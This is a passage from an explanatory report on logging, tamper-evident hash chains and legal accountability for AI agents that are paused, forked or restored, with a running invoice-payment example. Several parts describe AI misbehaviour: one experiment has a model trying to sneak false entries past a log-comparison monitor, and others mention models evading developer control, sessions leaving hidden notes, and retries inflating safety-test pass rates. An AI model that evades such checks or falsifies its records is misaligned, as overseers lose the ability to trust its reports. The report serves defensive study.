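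The record also has to cover the text the model received. A transcript isn't enough, as Paul's case showed, because the harness can restore every message and still leave out part of the system prompt. *ContextNest* (2026), which describes a system for supplying agents with versioned documents, gives an example record that lists the document version the agent read and a hash of what it fetched from elsewhere. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy is the right one, but can't recover the text if no copy survives.

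Finally, the investigator needs to know which copy of the agent performed each act. Two forks have the same name and history, so an ordinary log entry doesn't distinguish them.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight things about every action: what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which sources and environment were involved, which software versions were loaded, and which other agent delegated the task. Someone could use this record to answer most questions about a single payment. But the list does not include the checkpoint an agent started from or the branch it belongs to, so a resume needs its own entry.

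### How a hash chain works

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. It works like Memoir's summary of requests, with each log entry hashed together with the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

where H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table shows a chain for the invoice agent, with invented codes much shorter than real ones.

| i | Entry | h(i) |
|---|---|---|
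| 1 | Friday 16:10, agent asks for approval to pay €18,400 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Monday 9:10, manager approves, harness resumes the agent | b904 |
| 3 | Monday 9:11, harness saves state 7 (approved, not yet paid) | 2fd8 |
| 4 | Monday 9:12, agent sends €18,400 | e35a |

If somebody changes the time in entry 2, its hash is no longer b904. The hash of entry 3, 2fd8, was computed from b904, so it no longer matches either, and neither does e35a. Anyone who recalculates the chain from the start will find the first mismatch at entry 2.

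But the hash function isn't secret, so someone who controls the whole log can change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash, and the new chain will be consistent. Only a person who kept a copy of e35a somewhere else could notice.

The end of a chain is also weaker than the middle. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. In their design, each entry stores only the hash of the entry before it, so the chain exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but not at the last. Combining each batch of 100 events into a single hash, called a Merkle root, exposed the tampering at all ten. A pause makes this weakness more serious because the agent's last action before stopping remains the last entry until the agent resumes.

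### What a restart does to the chain

If the log is inside the recovery boundary, restoring state 7 also restores the log as it was at 9:11. Entry 4 disappears, the agent pays again, and the harness writes a new entry 4. The chain is valid and records one payment, although the bank has made two.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) warns that a compromised storage system could roll back an agent's state and its local log together, and recommends tying both to an outside record that only moves forward. An ordinary rollback can do the same damage. The simplest precaution is to keep the log out of the checkpoint. In the harness that *L3M* (2026) describes, going back to an earlier turn adds a marker to the log and erases nothing. An investigator would find the first payment, the rollback and the second payment in order.

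Forks cause a different problem, because each branch is a valid chain on its own. If copies A and B both start after entry 3, each adds its own entry 4 to the same hash, 2fd8. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such forks, neither the chain nor the batches revealed any of them. Publishing the batch hashes revealed all ten, because the second branch produced hashes that didn't match the published ones.

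A new session may also start a new chain. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that seals a separate package of evidence, called a capsule, for every process. An agent whose process ended on Friday and restarted on Monday would leave two capsules, each with a valid seal. The capsule format has a field for the parent run, but the software never filled it in. A failed search for one parent's 20 worker runs exposed the fault, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew an earlier claim that the system had linked all 20. Another part of the system does record the link, but an investigator with only the capsules couldn't tell which Friday run Monday's agent continued.

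### Linking the branches and anchoring the chain

The harness can connect the sessions by starting each new chain from the old one:

h′(0) = H(last hash before the checkpoint, resume record)

The resume record should name the parent session, the parent branch, the new branch, the checkpoint, the model and the person who authorised the resume, and include a hash of the first full request. Every later entry should carry the new branch's name. If branch A paid at 9:12 and branch B at 9:14, the investigator could then draw the two branches as a tree and attribute one payment to each. It would also help to put the branch's name in the payment reference so that it appears on the bank statement.

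Whoever controls the log could still rewrite these hashes. *Anchoring* makes this detectable by giving the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor or a timestamp service. If the company had sent e35a to its auditor at 9:12, a restored log without that hash would not match the auditor's record.

Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor their log on a public blockchain. If Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, they publish

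Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. With batches of 100, they estimate that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and almost $6,900 on the main Ethereum network. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of activity would be waiting for an anchor at any time. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the cheaper price to about $23.

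Few companies need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a hash chain is enough for internal audits if it is kept in storage that nobody can overwrite, and they recommend a blockchain mainly when the parties to a dispute have no intermediary they both trust. For the invoice agent, timing probably matters more than the choice of storage. The harness should anchor the chain when it stops the agent, even if the batch isn't full, because the last entries before the weekend could otherwise remain unprotected until Monday.

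A dishonest outside party could also show the company one history and its auditor another. Seyedkazemi Ardebili addresses this by having independent witnesses countersign each published hash.

### A valid chain can leave things out

An anchored chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since the anchoring, but not that the harness entered every event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken chain, but it lists three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

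Zhao proves that no signature or hash chain can show that a log is complete. Suppose the company claims that a person approved every payment. In one possible history, the claim is true. A second history is identical except for one extra payment that nobody approved and the harness never logged. The log, the signatures and the anchored hashes are the same in both, so any method that reads only those must give the same result for both. If it accepts the claim, it will be wrong in the second history.

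The claim that an agent made no unapproved payments is easier to disprove than to support. One confirmed payment disproves it if the approval records are complete and contain no approval for that payment. To support the claim, an auditor needs a record that the agent's own team doesn't write and that would include any unapproved payment, such as the bank statement.

As evidence, Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding agent, and made Aider's harness falsify the log during each run. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs because the harness computed the hashes from the already falsified text. A log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsehoods.

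The outside log records every request to the model, every reply, every program the agent starts and every file it changes. Dai and colleagues compare it with the harness's log to find events missing from the harness's log, and entries there that were invented or altered and so have no match in the outside log.

The 28 runs were an easy test, because the researchers knew in advance what was false. In a stricter test, they fixed the rules for the comparison before the runs, and the comparison still found 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. A model given the rules then tried to get false entries past the comparison, and all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded. After the researchers allowed each sentence in the outside log to account for only one entry, all 50 attempts failed.

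Harnesses also leave things out of their logs unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the logs showed that they were missing.

Reading a log more carefully is a poor substitute for having a second log to compare it with. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models whether logs had been altered. Two of them flagged 49 percent of the altered logs. The third flagged 85 percent, but it also flagged 42 percent of the unaltered ones.

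These runs lasted at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well an outside log would work over a weekend. Such a log should still suit restarts, because restoring the agent leaves the log unchanged. The log would also contain the system prompt sent with every request.

Investigators will still find gaps in the record and need a way to report them. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), agents sign their messages and cite the earlier messages they acted on. The system sorts this evidence into verified, suspect and missing. Missing messages widen the range of responsibility an agent may bear and never simply clear the agent. If the invoice agent's log has no entries between 9:12 and 9:20, the investigator should likewise report that its actions in those minutes are unknown, not that it did nothing. Du and Chen also point out that an auditor can't see influence outside the recorded messages,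 such as when two copies of an agent affect each other by editing the same spreadsheet.

### Three logging systems

The logging systems proposed in 2026 differ most in where they keep the log. Agent Flight Recorder runs beside the agent and publishes only its batch hashes. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the log on a separate machine, a gateway that allows or refuses each tool call. NovaFabric collects evidence inside each process and seals it afterwards.

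| System | Where it keeps the log | What it covers across sessions | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | On the agent's machine, with batch hashes on a blockchain | Actions that pass through the recorder, in one chain | 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for plain logging |
| aiAuthZ | On a gateway the agent has no login for | Identity checks and tool decisions from all sessions, in one chain | At most 30 microseconds per decision |
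| NovaFabric | In one capsule per process, with the seals in a shared log | Model calls, tool calls and some other events, without a link to the parent run | 76 kilobytes per run, and about 4.6 seconds per process in a follow-up study |

The overhead figures can't be used to rank the systems because they measure different things. aiAuthZ's time includes the decision as well as the logging, while Agent Flight Recorder takes about 30 milliseconds whenever it signs a batch. Both times are tiny compared with the 1.1 to 12.5 seconds that model calls took in Kodathala's tests. NovaFabric adds a fixed overhead for each process, which hardly matters for one restart after a weekend but would add up for an agent that restarts every few minutes.

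For an agent that often restarts, aiAuthZ keeps its log in the best of the three locations, because restoring the agent cannot alter the log. The gateway also requires every tool call to cite a recent signed message from a user. If the agent were paused over a weekend, Friday's message would probably have expired, so someone would have to send a new one, and the log would then show who restarted the work.

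However, the gateway can record only the calls that go through it. In Kodathala's tests with two agent programs, models whose built-in tools were left on used those tools and never called the gateway. The gateway also holds the keys that users sign with and could forge their signatures, so its log might not convince an outsider who distrusts the company.

NovaFabric is designed to cover more, but it has gaps. An early version silently lost all network events, file events and human approvals from every capsule, and a capsule with no approvals can still have a valid seal. After repairs, the capsules contained on average 65 percent of the kinds of evidence that each test scenario called for, partly because the software can't yet record some of them.

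None of the three evaluations covered an agent resumed from a checkpoint. A company could reasonably combine a payment gateway with an outside log of model requests and compare both with its bank statement.

### Keeping records while deleting personal data

An investigator may need the log years later, and the law can require companies to keep some logs. But the invoice agent's log contains names, email addresses and bank details that the company may have to delete. Deleting an entry would break the chain at that point.

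The usual solution is to hash the content separately and put only that hash in the chain:

entry(i) = (time, branch, type of action, H(content))

The company can then erase the content while every h(i) remains valid. aiAuthZ clears the encrypted content of old entries, keeps the entries themselves, and adds a new entry recording the erasure. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, so the company can show an auditor three events without revealing the rest. Destroying an event's key isn't enough to erase the event, because anyone with the key for the whole batch can regenerate the destroyed key.

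Whether this counts as deletion is a legal question. Kodathala says a company can meet its deletion duties this way and still keep the chain unbroken. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more cautious about European data protection law. They say the answer depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps records, and whether someone could connect the remaining details to a person. A plain hash of a bank account number is weak protection, since someone could hash every likely number until one matched. Adding a long random value to the number before hashing prevents this, as long as the company erases that value along with the content.

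Automatically removing sensitive data can also damage the record. In a test, an early version of NovaFabric's filter removed all 14 kinds of password and key, but also three of nine harmless items, including a run identifier that looked like a key. Without such identifiers, nobody can connect one session to the next.

Checkpoints need the same treatment as the log. If the company erases a supplier's contact details on Tuesday and restores Monday's checkpoint on Wednesday, the details come back. Erasure also makes some investigations impossible, because the company can't use a hash to recover what the model read. The company should work out how long after a payment someone might dispute it, and keep the encrypted content at least that long if the law allows.

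### When a safety test is interrupted

Companies may trust an agent because it passed a test, but long tests can also crash and be resumed. When UK AISI's testing program Inspect resumes a crashed test, it labels the restored events in the new log as coming from a prior run. Each checkpoint adds an event that records the turn, what triggered the checkpoint and the identifiers of the saved files. Inspect also carries over the tokens, cost, turns and time already used, and doesn't count the downtime against the time limit.

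A resumed run can still differ from an uninterrupted one because Inspect doesn't restore usage counted against limits that cover only part of a test, so an agent may get a fresh allowance for that part. By default, Inspect also deletes the checkpoints once the test succeeds, so an evaluator who wants to prove later which state Inspect loaded has to change that setting.

Evaluators using Inspect have to decide for themselves whether a resumed evaluation counts as one run. It seems reasonable to count it as one if the model, settings and instructions stayed the same, the budget carried over, and the evaluator decided beforehand when to resume. The log should show why each attempt stopped, which checkpoint the next one used, and how many attempts there were.

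The number of attempts matters because the agent gets another chance each time it is resumed. Suppose an agent refuses a fraudulent invoice 70 percent of the time. If the evaluator went back to a checkpoint after each failure, up to twice, and reported only the last attempt, the agent would appear to pass about 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.3³), assuming the attempts are independent. Crashes unrelated to the agent's behaviour don't cause this bias. But if the agent's mistakes tend to crash the test, automatic retries could inflate the pass rate in a similar way, even if no one intended it.

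Evaluators also have to keep the log of the crashed attempt. The restored history ends at the checkpoint, and with the default setting the agent may have processed another 500,000 tokens before the crash. If it paid the fraudster in that stretch and refused after resuming, the new log contains only the refusal. The evaluator should still record a failure, since in real use the money would be gone.

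## What do laws and standards assume about sessions?

A company with a complete log still has to know who is responsible for what its agent did. Lawmakers and standards bodies have begun to write rules that bear on this, and each set applies to something different, such as an AI system, a model, a permission or a person. A permission may expire over a weekend while the system and the person remain, so the same pause can matter a great deal under one set of rules and not at all under another.

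### A system with a lifetime

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Some of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and sells or supplies it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". A pause doesn't change this duty, because the system still exists while it is paused.

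The log has to help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Article 12 requires a start and end time for each use only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must also identify the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't define where one use ends and the next begins, or expressly require a record of who restarted the system. A careful provider might still log restarts under the general requirement to help identify risks, because a restart can create one. Zhao similarly complains that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

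The EU AI Act requires both providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) to keep the logs they control for at least six months, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Neither article mentions checkpoints, so a company could keep every log entry and still delete the saved states that the entries refer to.

Six months may also be too short. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the EU's AI Office five years from an infringement to fine the operators it supervises. The Office can also order them to keep any data it needs to check compliance, which could include checkpoints. But if the order came a year after a faulty resume, an operator that kept its records for only six months might already have deleted the relevant ones.

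The same regulation postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. For systems already in use on those dates, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An operator with an older system therefore has a reason to argue that it is still the same system after a change of model.

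Under the Act, providers can settle some of these questions in advance. A change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the requirements. The change must also affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. A provider that had planned for model upgrades could therefore replace the model without making a substantial modification. This resembles the engineering answer to the identity question, in which someone with authority decides which changes an agent can undergo and still count as the same agent.

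The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses, and paying suppliers is not much like any of them. An agent that decided which customers could buy on credit would more likely be high-risk. The European Union's 2026 regulation does mention "Agentic AI", but in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess AI systems.

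California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced models. Arbel and colleagues write that it requires these companies to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. They object that the law doesn't explain how to attribute an evasion when one model runs as millions of instances and starts subagents of its own. If one session left a hidden note and a later session acted on it, it would be hard to decide which had evaded control. But the law puts its duties on the developer, which is the same company in both sessions, so the objection matters mainly to someone who wants to hold the agent itself accountable.

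### Permissions that run out

Security standards cover sessions in much more detail. Under SP 800-207, a network security guide from the US standards agency NIST, a system evaluates each requester before granting access to a resource, and it grants that access for one session at a time. This works well for a paused agent, because Monday's agent would have to obtain access to the bank again. However, the protection depends on what the operator treats as a session. Paul's user thought he was having one conversation, while the harness was launching the agent separately for each message. An operator could make the opposite mistake and treat a three-week task as one session, and the system might then never review the bank login.

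The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a draft, which Zhao calls AIMS, on how agents prove who they are and obtain permissions. The draft builds on a common system in which an authorization server issues each permission as a *grant*. Under the draft, audit records must be tamper-evident and should let an investigator reconstruct what the agent did and what it was permitted to do.

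The draft's seven minimum fields for these records include the action the agent requested, but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A payment to the packaging supplier and one to a fraudster could therefore look much the same in a record that met the minimum. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty. It also leaves each organisation to write its own policy and decide what counts as compliance.

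Under AIMS, confirmations in an interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", a distinction that is especially useful for paused agents. In Zhao's example of the firm whose agent emails documents, the agent sends one to a press address after a user confirms the action in a chat window. The firm's policy requires a grant for every such email, and the authorization server has none for this one, so the user's confirmation alone does not authorize it.

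The finance manager's click on "approve" may be only a confirmation of this kind. The harness saves it in the transcript, and every restored copy of the agent receives it again. A grant stays on the authorization server and can name one payment and expire on a set date. Zhao's test also requires the grant to be valid at the moment of the action. If the manager approves a payment on Friday and the grant lasts 24 hours, the agent can't use the grant on Monday, even if its transcript still contains the approval.

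Documentation standards have another gap. According to Zhao, a 2026 NIST draft covers only datasets and models and leaves whole AI systems to future work. A company that claims "the deployed agent is the one we documented" therefore needs more than a description of the model. Zhao proposes comparing the identifiers in the run's records for the model, its tool descriptions, and controls such as the approval step with the versions that are supposed to be in force. A harness could make the same comparison before every resume, though Zhao doesn't propose it as a check on resumed agents. To catch a fault like Paul's, the company would also have to record the version of the full system prompt.

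### Which person, and which agent?

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI assistant improve the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, some of which start agents of their own. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents that examined the nearby networks no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that authorised the connection.

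Finding the responsible person is the problem of *thin identity* mentioned earlier, which Arbel and colleagues compare to the rules that make banks identify their customers. *IDs for AI Systems*, an early proposal of this kind by Alan Chan and colleagues in 2024, suggested giving identifiers to individual instances of a system, such as one chat session. If an agent is often paused, these identifiers would need to be linked, or Monday's agent might have one that couldn't be traced to anything.

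Identifying which AI agent caused a harm is the problem of *thick identity*. Arbel and colleagues think the law will also have to solve this problem, because the responsible person may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to foresee what the agent would do. They compare holding only people liable for what agents do to holding only Walmart liable when one of its employees commits murder. Walmart can't know every employee's plans, but the employee can choose not to commit the crime. Arbel and colleagues argue that if AI agents also adjust their behavior to disincentives and obstacles, penalizing the agents could prevent harm that no person was in a position to stop.

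Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why a penalty has to reach the right agent. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. But if both twins are satisfied as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty has done, or hand her money to Betty so that a court can't seize it. To deter the twins, the law has to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Arbel and colleagues conclude that accountability must follow the structure of an agent's goals.

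The example also works for one agent at two times. Suppose Friday's invoice agent cares only about what happens before it stops. A threat to suspend Monday's agent would then have no effect on Friday's. If both want the company's bills paid, the same threat could restrain Friday's agent too. Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that either is possible, since training changed what a model treated as itself. A court couldn't identify the right unit just from knowing which model the agent ran on.

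Arbel and colleagues accept that nobody can yet identify agents in this way. They admit that psychological continuity doesn't settle how much an agent can change and still be the same agent, and that two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals.

### A company that AIs run

They propose the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity owned by humans and run by AI, to avoid having to answer these questions. An A-corp can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

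A public register lists each A-corp, its owners and the codes for checking its digital signatures. When the owners set up an A-corp, they give one AI a private key with full powers. That AI can issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs. One token might allow an agent to inspect settings but not change them, while another might allow purchases up to $100 until a certain date. A bank checks the signature and the token's limits, and refuses any request outside those limits. Any action taken with a valid key or token is legally the A-corp's own, so the A-corp is liable even if a subagent went beyond its instructions.

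This helps when an agent is paused on Friday and resumed on Monday, because the bank doesn't have to decide whether it is the same agent. The A-corp existed all weekend, and the bank only has to check whether the token is valid.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself. Whatever an AI's goals are, it needs money and computing power to pursue them, and an A-corp would hold both. The AI with the main key therefore has a reason to share it only with AIs whose goals match its own. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the first controls the A-corp, it might let the second research taxi prices, and give it more power only after it has proved trustworthy. Some A-corps will misjudge whom to trust, waste their assets and fail. Those that survive should behave like single agents with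 consistent goals, the kind of agent that penalties can influence.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to choose a registered one, and some buyers and sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require registration for AI agents that take significant actions, and require businesses to check an agent's credentials.

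### Would penalties reach the next session?

Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI need not fear punishment for penalties to work, as long as it changes its behaviour when a penalty would get in the way of its goal. Their online simulation, in which readers can watch language models respond to different legal incentives, is some evidence that a model will take account of a penalty described in its context.

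However, pauses make the objection harder to answer. Arbel and colleagues assume that an agent learns about legal consequences while it is operating. Suppose a court fines the A-corp in March for something its agent did in January. The agent that starts work in April will know about the fine only if the harness puts it in the context or someone trains the model on it. A summary could omit the fine as easily as it omits a standing rule. Selection might still work without memory, because A-corps that kept paying fines would run out of money, but only after other people had been harmed.

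Copying a checkpoint also copies any keys stored in it. If it contains the A-corp's main key, every fork can act as the A-corp, and so can a thief who restores the checkpoint. Arbel and colleagues' design lets an A-corp revoke tokens, but this helps only if someone notices the extra copy. A safer harness would keep the keys out of the checkpoint and issue a new token after each resume.

The owners may have weak incentives too. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit an owner's loss to the value of their stake, so an owner could invest little in an A-corp and accept the risk of losing it. They answer that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital or serves as cover for fraud, and that the limit could be dropped if it worked badly. They also acknowledge that an owner who disagrees with the AIs' goals could withdraw all the money. An agent that expected this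 would have less reason to protect the A-corp's assets.

Other critics worry that A-corps would give money and power to AIs that might later turn against people, or would slowly leave AIs in control of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that dangerous AIs would seek resources anyway, and that governments can tax or confiscate assets they know about. This is a reasonable argument for registration but a less convincing one for letting AIs manage the assets, since a government could also register agents that own nothing.

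### Keeping one responsible person

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes roughly that approach, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). AULA would register each AI system as a legal object and tie it to one or more identified legal persons (people or companies). Software would check the agent's actions against legal terms attached to the registration, including the law in force at that moment.

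Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the permission was entitled to. Their definition of an agent includes a copy that an agent makes of itself, so a fork wouldn't fall outside their scheme just because no person started it.

Existing law already leans toward holding companies responsible for what their AI agents do. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case cited by Blycha and colleagues, the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. Blycha and colleagues argue that a company can't defend itself by saying its agent was unpredictable. Published incidents have shown agents exceeding their instructions, so this kind of harm is foreseeable even when the details aren't. In their view,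 a responsible director could not approve such an agent without some way to limit and withdraw its authority.

The weakness of this approach is that a person can't supervise every decision an agent makes, which is also what led Arbel and colleagues to propose A-corps. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether the person should be liable even when not at fault. If so, they warn, companies may avoid agents altogether unless they have a practical way to manage and insure the risk. They also say the architecture still needs to be tested in practice.

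For the invoice agent, keeping responsibility with the company seems clearly better than using an A-corp. The company is easy to find and can pay for its mistakes. It also controls, or at least chooses, the harness, where most of the failures that follow a pause originate. A company that knows it will bear the loss has a good reason to pin the payment rules and keep a list of used approvals. The case for penalising an agent directly is stronger when its owner has disappeared or when it works for months without anyone checking it.

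### Three resumes and a missing €18,400

Suppose the invoice agent resumes in three ways. In the first, the operator replaces the model over the weekend, and on Monday the new model sends the money to an account number from a fraudster's email. The old model would have phoned the supplier first. In the second, the harness starts two copies from one checkpoint and both pay the supplier. In the third, the agent pays correctly on Monday, but on Wednesday an IT technician restores an older checkpoint to recover a lost spreadsheet. The restored agent finds the manager's approval in its transcript and pays again.

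The table assumes, for the sake of argument, that the EU's high-risk rules apply to the agent. It leaves out California's law, which deals with catastrophes and provides no answer in any of the three cases.

| Rules and what they attach to | New model | Two copies | Restored by the technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: the system | The company has a deployer's duties. No answer on who bears the loss | The same. Article 12 doesn't require the log to tell the copies apart | The same. Article 12 doesn't expressly require the technician's name |
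| AIMS, as Zhao describes it: the grant | Can show whether the manager approved this account. No answer on liability | Can show whether she approved one payment or two. No answer on liability | Can show whether the grant was still valid. No answer on liability |
| A-corp of Arbel and colleagues: the key | The A-corp, and its owners up to their stake | The A-corp, for both payments | The A-corp. No general answer on the technician |
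| AULA of Blycha and colleagues: the registered person | The company, if it is the registered person | The company, if both copies are tied to it | The company. The technician's authority to restart the agent would need checking |

In the first case, everyone would probably look to the company first, and the main dispute would be between the company and whoever supplied the new model or the harness. The EU's definition of a substantial modification could matter here, though it wouldn't decide who has to replace the €18,400. If the provider had planned for model upgrades in its assessment, replacing the model wouldn't count as a substantial modification. If it hadn't, and the new model made the system less compliant, the company could no longer rely on the old assessment.

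The second case can be resolved without deciding which copy was the real agent. Legally, the company has paid one bill twice and can ask the supplier for its money back. Under the A-corp scheme, both payments would carry valid credentials, so both would count. A token with a total limit of €18,400 could have stopped the second payment, but only if the bank added up what the two copies spent. Similarly, two copies can both present the same grant under AIMS unless the company's policy limits it to one payment and some system keeps count.

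These rules leave the largest gap in the third case. The finance manager approved one payment and had no part in the restore. The technician had permission to restore files but may not have known that doing so would restart a payment. The company is responsible to outsiders for what both of them did, but none of these rules clearly divides that responsibility within the company, because none treats resuming an agent as a decision that somebody makes.

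A company could allow only certain employees to resume an agent that has access to money, and require them to check first which approvals the agent has already used. The resume record would then include the name of someone who had agreed to take responsibility for the restart. Under this rule, the technician would have had to ask the finance department before restoring Monday's checkpoint, or else retrieve the spreadsheet from a copy that had no bank login.
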